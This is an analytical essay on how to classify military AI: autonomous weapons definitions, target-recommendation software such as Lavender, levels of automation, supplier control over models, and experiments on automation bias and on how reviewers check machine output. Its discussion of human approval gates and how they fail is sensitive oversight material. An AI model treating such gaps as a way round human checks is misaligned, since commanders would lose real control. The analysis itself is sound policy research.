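A ship's close-in defence gun is the easiest case. The US Navy has had such guns since the 1980s. They can detect and fire at an incoming missile faster than any person could, and the crew can intervene. On a crewed American ship, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and exempt from senior review. It also fits the UN wording, which applies even if a weapon is defensive or destroys objects without killing anybody. A characterisation only settles which weapons a set of rules applies to. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegates who wanted a broad characterisation pointed out that it would not ban every weapon it covered.

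Radar-homing missiles are harder to place because the name covers weapons that work differently. Operators can send the Israeli Harpy to an area without knowing where the enemy's radars are. It circles, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People have decided that hostile radars are lawful targets and have compiled the library, but the Harpy finds the particular radar, so it is autonomous under both definitions.

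Suppose the crew instead sends the Harpy against one radar they have already located. The weapon is now semi-autonomous by the logic of the American tank example, but it is still autonomous on the UN chair's reading because it can still search for targets on its own. A simpler missile that can only home in on a radar the crew has selected would not be autonomous under either definition.

Some drones can finish an attack by themselves. If jamming cuts the radio link after a pilot picks out a vehicle, the drone keeps following the vehicle and hits it. The directive classifies this as semi-autonomous because the drone only guides itself to a target that a person selected. The UN exclusion for human-chosen targets also covers it, provided the drone can't do more than that.

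If a drone loses the vehicle it was tracking behind some trees and then locks on to a similar one, it has chosen a target. Whether a weapon does this could depend on a setting. The Israeli SPICE-250 can recognise types of target, and its users set the policy for attacking secondary ones. A buyer who wants to classify such a weapon needs to know what it does when it can't find its original target, which a sales demonstration may not show.

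| System and use | Directive 3000.09 | UN working characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised; no senior review | Inside |
| Harpy sent to search an area | Autonomous; senior review | Inside |
| Harpy sent against one known radar | Semi-autonomous in that use; senior review because it can also hunt | Inside, on the chair's reading |
| Drone that can only finish an attack on a vehicle its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Outside |
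| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not a weapon system | Outside |

(The directive binds only American forces, so the Harpy's entries assume that the United States had bought it.)

### A line or a matter of degree

Horowitz and Kahn would ask how autonomous a weapon is, and they think it is a mistake to look for a yes-or-no answer. For them, autonomy is the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. They also point out that some autonomy is decades old. During the Vietnam War, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had identified as targets.

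The table partly supports them. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a Harpy that spends hours searching a region both count as autonomous, although the Harpy has far more chances to hit something nobody meant to attack. A weapon that hunted people through a city would also be in that class. A commander could therefore learn very little about the danger from the class alone.

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues for keeping the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 25 as the foundation for every later provision and warns against narrowing it. Rules on testing, human control and predictability need a definite set of weapons to apply to. If governments had only a scale of autonomy, each could argue that its own weapon fell just below the point at which the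 duties begin.

The ICRC also wants further distinctions among autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops may temporarily be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. An earlier draft restricted these weapons to military objects, but that restriction was gone by the summer.

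The ICRC's wider legal position is more vulnerable. It holds that people must make the legal assessments for every strike that might follow before they activate the weapon. Sari replies that nobody can verify a specific target before the weapon has found one. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't draw. Sari's objection looks sound, but it concerns when verification can happen and who can do it. Sari wants to keep the existing line at the choice of the specific target.

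The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The December draft drew a line to decide which weapons its rules covered, then called for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, all of which are matters of degree. Horowitz and Kahn draw a firm line between weapons and the software that recommends targets. A record can hold both kinds of information, with a yes-or-no entry for whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself and separate entries for its limits. Graded scales of automation try to rank the second kind.

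### Software that recommends targets

The biggest weakness of sorting by weapon autonomy is that it leaves out target recommenders such as Lavender. Lavender could contribute to many more deaths than a ship's gun, but it fits none of the directive's classes, and the UN wording doesn't cover it either. Under that wording, targeting software counts if it and a weapon form an integrated system that attacks without an operator's intervention. The software doesn't count if an officer has to approve each target, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each one.

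The December draft called on states to reduce automation bias in connection with autonomous weapons. But that bias matters most when a person is supposed to check a machine's recommendation, and the draft's wording doesn't cover that arrangement.

CSIS proposes counting targeting software as a weapon system, but this may not close the gap because its definition still requires that the software can attack without further human intervention. That would cover a program that commands a group of drones by itself, but apparently not one that sends a list of targets to an officer for approval. CSIS also says its approach would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a far wider category that would probably include Lavender. The Pentagon would have to choose between these two versions before it could write a rule.

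Some software may still qualify as an autonomous weapon. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and Bloomberg obtained the text. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the story, the doctrine envisages moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions included attacks, targeting software linked to weapons would start to resemble an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which is consistent with the doctrine because the doctrine describes the future.

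Members of Congress have noticed the gap. In June, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and listed targeting recommendations alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would go further and extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

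Extending the directive this way would give target recommenders some of the scrutiny they now lack, but "mission planning" is a very broad term. It could cover software that calculates fuel loads and flight routes, which the officials who review autonomous weapons would then have to spend time on. A separate rule based on workflow role would be more precise. It could require a review of any system whose output identifies a person, object or place to attack, whether or not an officer approves each strike. That rule would cover Lavender and Gospel but not fuel-planning software.

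## Grading how much decision authority is delegated

An officer who approves each of Lavender's suggestions after a few seconds has handed over much of the judgement about whom to attack. A clerk who accepts whatever a benefits program calculates has done something similar with lower stakes. People usually delegate only parts of a job to a machine, task by task and to different degrees, and they do so with office software as much as with weapons. This is the best reason to classify military AI by delegation. The same measure covers pay-office software, ships' guns and the target recommenders that a category limited to autonomous weapons leaves out.

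Naval weapons differ by degree in how much of the targeting decision people delegate to them, as van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) show in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. People choose a guided torpedo's target before launch, and the torpedo only carries out that choice. A naval mine can wait for a ship that matches a stored sound signature, so people have specified the target less precisely. An uncrewed vessel might attack any contact its software classifies as a threat. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, doubts anyone can say exactly where in this range a machine stops carrying out a decision and starts making one.

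Conn would therefore assess each autonomous capability separately, including those in decision support systems. The proposed record has eleven fields, including the capability's outside dependencies and how users might misuse it. In Conn's example, a weapon with facial recognition could fire only at one person whose identity it has confirmed, search a public place for a particular person, or attack everyone with some feature, such as wearing glasses. The recognition software might be much the same in all three cases, but people delegate far more decision authority to the weapon in the last.

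In law, delegating a decision to a machine doesn't pass responsibility to it. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the US Navy's research centre CNA, replaced "ceding decision-making authority" with "transferring decision-making capabilities" in its research question because lawyers agree that a machine can't hold authority or be accountable. A grade of delegation therefore measures how far people let a system settle a question, not how much responsibility they have given up.

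### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms with varying amounts of computer help. With an experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, an operator could program the steps for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box. The computer then ran the steps, and the operator could take over at any point by pulling on the control stick. The terms "manual" and "automatic" were too crude to describe this arrangement.

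In the form that most later writers use, the ten levels are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
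8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts on everything and ignores the person.

The steps between levels differ in kind as well as in size. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. If the person doesn't answer a proposal, it lapses at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. A commander would probably care much more about the step from 5 to 6 than the step from 8 to 9.

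A single number also can't describe a machine that gathers information by itself but leaves every decision to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by grading four functions separately:

- Information acquisition is sensing and recording, such as pointing a radar at part of the sky.
- Information analysis is drawing conclusions from the data, such as predicting an aircraft's path.
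- Decision selection is choosing what to do, such as which aircraft to intercept.
- Action implementation is doing it, such as launching the interceptor.

The ten levels fit decision selection best because they mostly describe options and approvals. A designer has to adapt the wording for the other three functions.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design method. Automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who proposes a level for a function should ask whether it would overload the operators, leave them unaware of the situation, make them complacent or let their skills decay. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and revises the level if necessary. The method doesn't treat higher levels as better, and the right level may differ between functions.

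### Two systems with the same average

Suppose an armed force scores two systems from 1 to 10 on each function. The first is an intelligence tool that directs drone cameras, analyses the footage and gives an officer a short list of possible targets, but can't start an attack. The second is a gun that protects a base against drones. Soldiers point its sensors and identify the contacts, with a little help from software. The computer then chooses which hostile contact to shoot at, fires, and reports what it did.

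| Function | Intelligence tool | Base-defence gun |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 8 | 3 |
| Information analysis | 8 | 3 |
| Decision selection | 3 | 7 |
| Action implementation | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Both systems average 5. At level 5, the computer acts once a person approves, and neither system works that way.

Their risks also differ. The officer may catch the intelligence tool's mistakes, but may see only footage that the software has already filtered, and the same error could recur on lists sent to many officers. If a soldier at the base marks a friendly helicopter as hostile, the gun may hit it within seconds, but the danger is limited to the gun's range. A tester would check what the intelligence tool discards and how quickly the crew can stop the gun. A buyer who saw only that both systems scored five would have no reason to order different tests.

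Averaging the levels is also a mistake because the scale is ordinal, so any other numbering that keeps the order is just as valid. Suppose an official thinks the step up to level 8 is large and renumbers levels 8, 9 and 10 as 10, 11 and 12. The intelligence tool now averages (10 + 10 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 6, and the gun still averages 5. Another official thinks the step is tiny and numbers level 8 as 7.5. The tool then averages 4.75, which is lower than the gun's average. The officials agree on the facts and the order of the levels but disagree about which system has more delegated authority.

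Giving some functions more weight wouldn't fix this, because the weights would multiply ranks whose spacing nobody has measured. Taking each system's highest score avoids the spacing problem, but it would rank the intelligence tool above the gun just because the tool points its own cameras.

The four scores are useful if officials keep them separate. A rule could require senior approval for any system at level 6 or above in both choosing and carrying out an attack, which would cover the gun but not the tool. Officials can also say that one system has been given more authority than another if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. This test doesn't rank the tool and the gun against each other, which seems right.

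### Six things a level leaves out

Two systems can have the same level for decisions but divide authority very differently. A program that orders spare parts when a clerk approves is at level 5, and so is one that fires an interceptor when a watch officer approves. To tell such systems apart, a record needs to state who sets the goal, who narrows the options, who approves, what happens if nobody responds, who can stop the action, and who is accountable for it.

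People often set the goal long before the system runs. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised as it arises. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues also cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political choice to go to war to the strike itself. A level of delegated authority typically describes one of those stages, so a record should include which stage it describes and who set the goal beforehand.

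When software narrows the options, how much decision authority people have delegated depends on where the software's criteria came from. If the commander wrote the criteria and the software only applies them, the commander has done much of the narrowing in advance. If the software learned the criteria from past strikes, perhaps nobody in the chain of command could state them.

An entry for approval should name the approver's post, not just "a human", because a clerk, a platoon leader and a general have different powers and see different information. The entry should also record how much time the approver has, because approval means little if there isn't time to examine the proposal.

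The effect of an operator's silence is easy to overlook until the workload rises. Suppose proposals arrive once a minute and an operator needs three minutes to check each one. In an hour, the operator can check 20 of the 60. If the system needs approval, the other 40 wait. If it gives the operator three minutes to veto, the other 40 go ahead unchecked. These two arrangements are next to each other on the ten-level scale. Doing nothing isn't always the safe response, though, since a ship that holds its fire may be hit. Some systems have a sensible default other than attacking or waiting, such as a drone that flies home when it loses its radio link.

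The person who approves an action may be unable to stop it. For example, an officer who authorises a missile launch may have no way to recall the missile. The ability to stop a system may also lie with someone who approved nothing, such as a technician who can shut down a faulty drone. In their questions on command and control, Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a commander can deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way and how quickly control can be restored after a failure or enemy action. Both depend on communications, so an entry that lists the operator as able to stop the system may need to note that enemy jamming could prevent this.

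People can't always influence the events they are responsible for. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) described new jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. If such an operator suddenly has to handle an emergency that the machine can't, they may be blamed for a design that never allowed enough time. Stumborg and colleagues want a named human to be legally accountable for every component at every moment, and to understand how that component works. They recognise that this will be difficult if forces assemble an attack at the last moment from whatever sensors and weapons are available, since the commander may not know in advance which components will be used.

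### Checklists and permissions

CNA's study covers far more than these six items. Stumborg and colleagues extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, along with material on self-driving cars, facial recognition and loan decisions. They removed duplicates and any concerns that weren't about law or ethics, weren't specific to autonomy or couldn't be tested. They sorted the remaining 565 questions into 13 "dimensions of autonomous decision-making".

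The degree of autonomy is only one of the 13 dimensions. Stumborg and colleagues avoid the word "level" because it suggests rigid bands, whereas they see autonomy as a spectrum. They ask whether people can adjust the degree of autonomy when their tolerance for risk falls. Other dimensions cover the length and area of a mission, the records available to investigators, and whether the system has any military advantage over a non-autonomous one. They also ask whether the system can report its own malfunctions to the operator. If it cannot, the commander has to reduce the risk or accept it.

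The checklist by Stumborg and colleagues is thorough, but it doesn't sort systems into classes. They deliberately left the questions unranked because their importance depends on the operation. Two systems could each fail 20 questions and have nothing else in common. The study also treats a machine as only a decision aid if a human has to approve before it acts. That is a clear rule for accountability, but it doesn't distinguish an officer who spends an hour reviewing a proposal from one who spends five seconds.

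A proposal from Brazil sets permissions by type of work. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, designed it for AI agents, which are systems that can plan a task, query databases and use other software over many steps. The agents would have different access and freedom in four settings:

| Type of employment | What the agent may use | What it may do |
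|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive data on logistics, finance and maintenance | Gather data and write reports with more freedom than elsewhere, without directly affecting operational systems |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios; generals and the defence ministry decide |
| Operational | Command data for a theatre of war | Propose courses of action for the operational commander to approve |
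| Tactical | Sensor data from a platform or unit, possibly in real time | Give alerts and suggestions; any effect on weapons stays under direct human control |

A human must approve any recommendation that would affect an operational or weapon system. The scheme's main strength is that it separates access to information from freedom to act. For example, a tactical agent may have access to live radar data but only be able to issue warnings. A contract drafter could fairly easily turn each row into requirements.

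It is less useful as a scale of delegation. In the strategic, operational and tactical rows, the agent advises and people decide, so the rows differ mostly in the data and in who decides. The gate records approval but not who narrowed the options. Braga and colleagues suggest that the agent could, among other tasks, rank targets by criteria that commanders have set. A commander who sees only the top of that ranking has delegated part of the decision before reaching the gate. The design is conceptual and has no prototype. For a future trial, Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how often people override the agent and how long they take to approve, which would help show whether the gate works as a real check.

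### Authority in the supplier's hands

All these schemes divide authority between a machine and the people who use it. The company that supplies the machine can also change what it does. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
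- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses to do or passes to a higher level
- what the logs record and who can review them
- who gives final approval

A system can keep a person in the loop and still fail on several of these. Suppose a supplier updates a language model overnight. The officer still has the same screen and approval button, but the model now refuses some requests it used to answer and ranks the rest differently. Every score on the ten-level scale stays the same. Wei and Shu call this version drift. Suppliers can also build use limits into a model, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold the information a customer would need to work out why it refused a request. Over time, a force may also get used to one product and start treating that product's limits as its own policy.

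Wei and Shu's main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic continued to restrict the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk. Wei and Shu don't take a side on the limits themselves, and a classification needn't either. Some people will see a supplier's refusal as interference with a lawful government and others will see it as a useful safeguard, but either way a commander needs to know before an operation that the supplier might refuse.

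The supplier can narrow the options and sometimes stop the action, so it belongs under those two headings in the record. It doesn't command, because it has no recognised power to order an attack and doesn't answer for one as a commander does. A buyer could also record whether the force can keep a model at a fixed version, go back to an earlier one, or switch suppliers. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

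Wei and Shu would put replaceable commercial models inside a state-owned software layer that handles limits, logs and approvals. This sounds sensible, but the argument is conceptual, and outsiders can't check the full design because Wei and Shu keep parts of it as a trade secret. State ownership of the layer also wouldn't remove the models' influence, because an approval screen won't restore a kind of target that every available model leaves off the list.

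### The case against levels

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, reviewed many of the department's own studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers and in some ways harmful.

The Defense Science Board's main complaint was that a level describes the computer rather than how well the computer and its operator work together, which is what matters. A programme that aims for "level 8 by 2020" will add functions to the machine and may neglect the displays that tell people what the machine is doing. The Board blamed this approach for brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever something unexpected happened. It also had a practical reason to dislike levels, because it wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy and thought they encouraged fear of machines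 acting without limits.

The other complaint was that a system doesn't have a single level. A drone may fly between waypoints by itself while a person decides where to point its camera, which puts it at two levels at once. The division of work between person and machine can also change when the drone takes off, meets bad weather or receives a new target. According to the board, Sheridan meant the levels to describe the state of a human and machine at a given time, but planners had misread them as stages for vehicles to advance through. Sheridan seems to have been surprised, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

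The second complaint is hard to dispute, but the evidence for the first is weaker. The board reported that one drone patrol might need 170 people to support it, which suggests a design problem. But it attributed that figure to demand growing from an expected 20 patrols to 85 around the clock, not to anyone's use of levels.

Instead of using levels, the board proposed that designers consider the user's scope of control, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a mission, then the phases of the mission, and finally trade-offs such as peak performance against the ability to cope with surprises. Three years later, Bornstein (2015) presented the same framework in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* on behalf of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, so the idea had at least some support inside the department.

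Some human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, doubt the evidence behind levels of automation. They debated it in a journal's special issue, which David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened with a paper on the assumptions behind such frameworks. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* linked the debate to the rush by makers of cars, trucks and drones to automate. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning examined a 2014 meta-study that pooled 18 experiments, only four of which had used anyone other than students. One of those four recruited military personnel but gave them tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that such results don't carry over to complex workplaces, a category that would include wartime command posts.

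### Grading each function

Much of this criticism is about assigning one level to a whole vehicle for a whole mission, and it applies less to grading each function separately. The Defense Science Board itself described autonomy as a continuum from full human control to systems that people only supervise. It wanted designers to state openly which functions go to the computer and which to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues had offered a way to do that twelve years earlier.

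Designers have found intermediate levels useful because they would otherwise often have had to give a task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested various divisions of a simulated control task. Operators benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, operators who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were worse at recovering. These effects depended on how far that one function was automated, so a designer who knew only the system's overall level could not have predicted them.

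An experiment on flying and weapon release supports the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), partial automation meant that the computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than under partial or full automation, but pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The study recommends leaving the final release to the pilot on performance grounds alone. "Partial automation" could also describe a system in which the pilot finds the targets and the computer fires, but this result does not support that arrangement.

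These are controlled experiments, so Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts apply to them too. The experiments give good reason to think that the division of functions matters, but they are weak evidence about which division will work in a real headquarters. Levels have nonetheless become part of ordinary design practice. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, lists them from high to low.

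Grading by function does not address the board's point that the division of work changes during a mission. Grading four functions in each of three mission phases would take 12 scores, or 36 if three ranks of user were scored separately. Few officers would fill in such a form carefully. A shorter form could ask for the highest level the settings permit for each function, and ask the six questions about authority only where an error could lead to an attack or other serious harm. The drone's automatic landing would then need one number, while its choice of targets would need a full entry, including who may raise the level during the mission.

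## Recording what a system does to the organisation around it

Suppose two units install the same target recommender, and each has 10 reviewers and requires an officer to approve every target. In the first unit, the software nominates 20 targets an hour, so a reviewer can spend half an hour on each. In the second, it nominates 1,000 an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each. The workflow role is the same in both units, neither system is an autonomous weapon, and both would get the same score on a form that based delegation on the software's settings. Yet reviewers in the first unit have time to investigate a target and reject it, while those in the second can do little more than glance at it.

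The best reason to record organisational effects is that the time, knowledge and standing that make an approval a real check depend much more on the unit than on the software. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases it seems to weaken that role.

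### The reviewers' time

Ten reviewers have a combined 36,000 seconds in an hour, which gives them 36 seconds for each of 1,000 nominations. This estimate is generous because it assumes that nobody pauses. If each reviewer loses ten minutes an hour to breaks and handovers, the figure falls to 30 seconds. If half the nominations arrive in the first ten minutes, reviewers have to check each of those in 12 seconds to keep up. Requiring two people to check every nomination as an added safeguard cuts each check to 18 seconds unless the unit finds more reviewers.

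Planners will find it more useful to start from the time a proper check takes. If each check takes five minutes, ten reviewers can check 120 nominations an hour, and checking 1,000 in an hour would need 84 reviewers. The commander can add reviewers, limit how many nominations the software sends, or let most of them wait. Otherwise reviewers will have to decide on most nominations without a proper check, though the unit will still be complying with its approval rule.

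An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. They might spend 10 seconds on each of 900 routine nominations and four and a half minutes on each of the other 100, and the average would still be 36 seconds. This could be sensible, depending on who decided which nominations were routine. If the software did, the unit has delegated another part of the decision to it.

The time a reviewer spends on a decision is also only a rough guide to the judgement they exercise. A reviewer may need 36 seconds to confirm a radar site that three other sources have already located, while half an hour is of little use if the reviewer can see only a name and a score.

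### Six effects

A record of organisational effects could have six entries:

- **Cases per reviewer:** how many outputs each reviewer has to settle in an hour, both on average and at the busiest time.
- **Time per decision:** how long reviewers spend on a case before they approve or reject it, including the spread as well as the average.
- **Staff removed or added:** which posts the unit cut, created or moved because of the system, and what checks those people used to make.
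- **Skills lost:** what staff could do unaided before the system arrived and now do worse.
- **Who can challenge an output:** which posts can reject or delay it, what evidence they can see, and how often they use the power.
- **Who investigates errors:** which person or body examines a mistake, whether they are independent of the unit, and whether they can get the supplier's logs.

The first two entries can come from the software's own logs, but the others take more work. The staffing entry should record what people did as well as how many there were. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a US Army corps that used Maven to do with 20 people the kind of targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 probably did work that nobody misses, such as copying data between systems, but others may have noticed when a report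 looked wrong.

Loss of skill takes the longest to appear. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. On this view, ethical judgement needs practice, so soldiers who regularly leave hard choices to software may become worse at making them. This seems plausible, but the paper raises it as a concern and doesn't test it. To test it, a unit would need to measure how well its staff worked before the system arrived, then have them do the same work unaided every few months.

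The rate at which reviewers reject outputs is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If they reject 1 per cent, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A unit could test the reviewers by planting known errors in the queue during exercises and counting how many they catch.

The entry on investigations matters because the person who pressed the button is the easiest one to blame. Devitt (2022) describes "cooked apples", good soldiers whose organisation puts them in a position where they can't exercise proper judgement and who are then blamed for the outcome. Devitt argues that a person is morally blameworthy only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. To find out whether operators meet these conditions, Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to interviews in which experts recount a difficult decision, and adapting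 a workplace-safety tool to assess the psychological risks of working with AI.

Suppliers may not accept the blame either. At a UN webinar summarised in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026), a panellist said that vendors' evaluations place responsibility for use on the armed force, while policymakers may assume that the vendor has already built legal and ethical considerations into the product. If nobody has settled who is responsible before an error occurs, the investigation could begin with an argument about it.

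Even with careful review of each target, an AI system could greatly increase the number of targets, which is the larger concern in Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The law permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only so many targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if every target were lawful, attacking them all could cause far more destruction. The number of cases per reviewer wouldn't reveal this increase if the unit hired enough reviewers, so the record should also give the total number of nominations and attacks. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and that an army set on widespread destruction might pursue it without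 AI, as far as its human capacity allowed.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

The experiments have found automation bias, its opposite (algorithm aversion, or rejecting machine output that deserved acceptance) and no effect at all. A buyer therefore can't assume that human review is weak everywhere, so there is reason to measure each unit.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could switch answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI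 or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI. Those with the least background switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people learn enough to trust AI before they learn its limits.

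The curve measures switching, though, and switching isn't always a mistake. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment shows that background knowledge affects how people respond to a machine, but it doesn't give a rate of automation bias that a buyer could apply to trained officers.

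Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. These figures seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, which better measures how often bad advice misled people.

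Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in about 524 of them. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and didn't switch would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

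The cadets' better performance may come from their training, but the comparison can't establish this because the cadets were volunteers and did the task three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which they built a replica of an AI targeting system. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detail about the basis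 for a recommendation.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this study and warns against relying too much on a single result. The study is good evidence against the idea that soldiers simply defer to machines. But a lower approval rate for AI advice doesn't show how many bad recommendations the participants would have caught. People may also be more careful in an experiment than they would be weeks into a war.

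Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees aimed with a computer mouse and clicked to shoot if they identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to whether trainees made the right decision. The trainees could see the stranger, and Dobos and colleagues think they trusted their own eyes. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. We also can't learn much from it about software like Lavender, whose users can't check a score against a picture of what the person is doing.

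Research on senior officers has so far measured their attitudes instead of their decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated a series of imaginary military AI systems whose features varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how much each feature affected trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. These officers don't seem to trust AI uncritically, but they were rating imaginary systems, and Lushenko notes that the survey didn't recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

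The experiments suggest that reliance on a machine varies with training, the stakes and what else the person can see. None of them tested people who had a long queue of targets and a commander who wanted it cleared. A classification therefore shouldn't assign a fixed level of automation bias to every target recommender. Kahn and colleagues also note that a unit can rely too much on software without any individual being biased, because staff may be following procedures that call for more trust in the output than its accuracy justifies. A record of the unit's procedures could reveal this problem, which an experiment on individuals would miss.

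### Patriot and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn, citing the British defence ministry's 2004 report, describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

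Patriot crews could engage targets manually, but they usually left the system on its automated settings. A list of the system's modes would include the manual option but not this practice, which a record of organisational effects would add. We can't determine from this case how much of the blame belongs to the practice, because the equipment also failed. We also can't infer from two incidents how often crews caught the system's errors.

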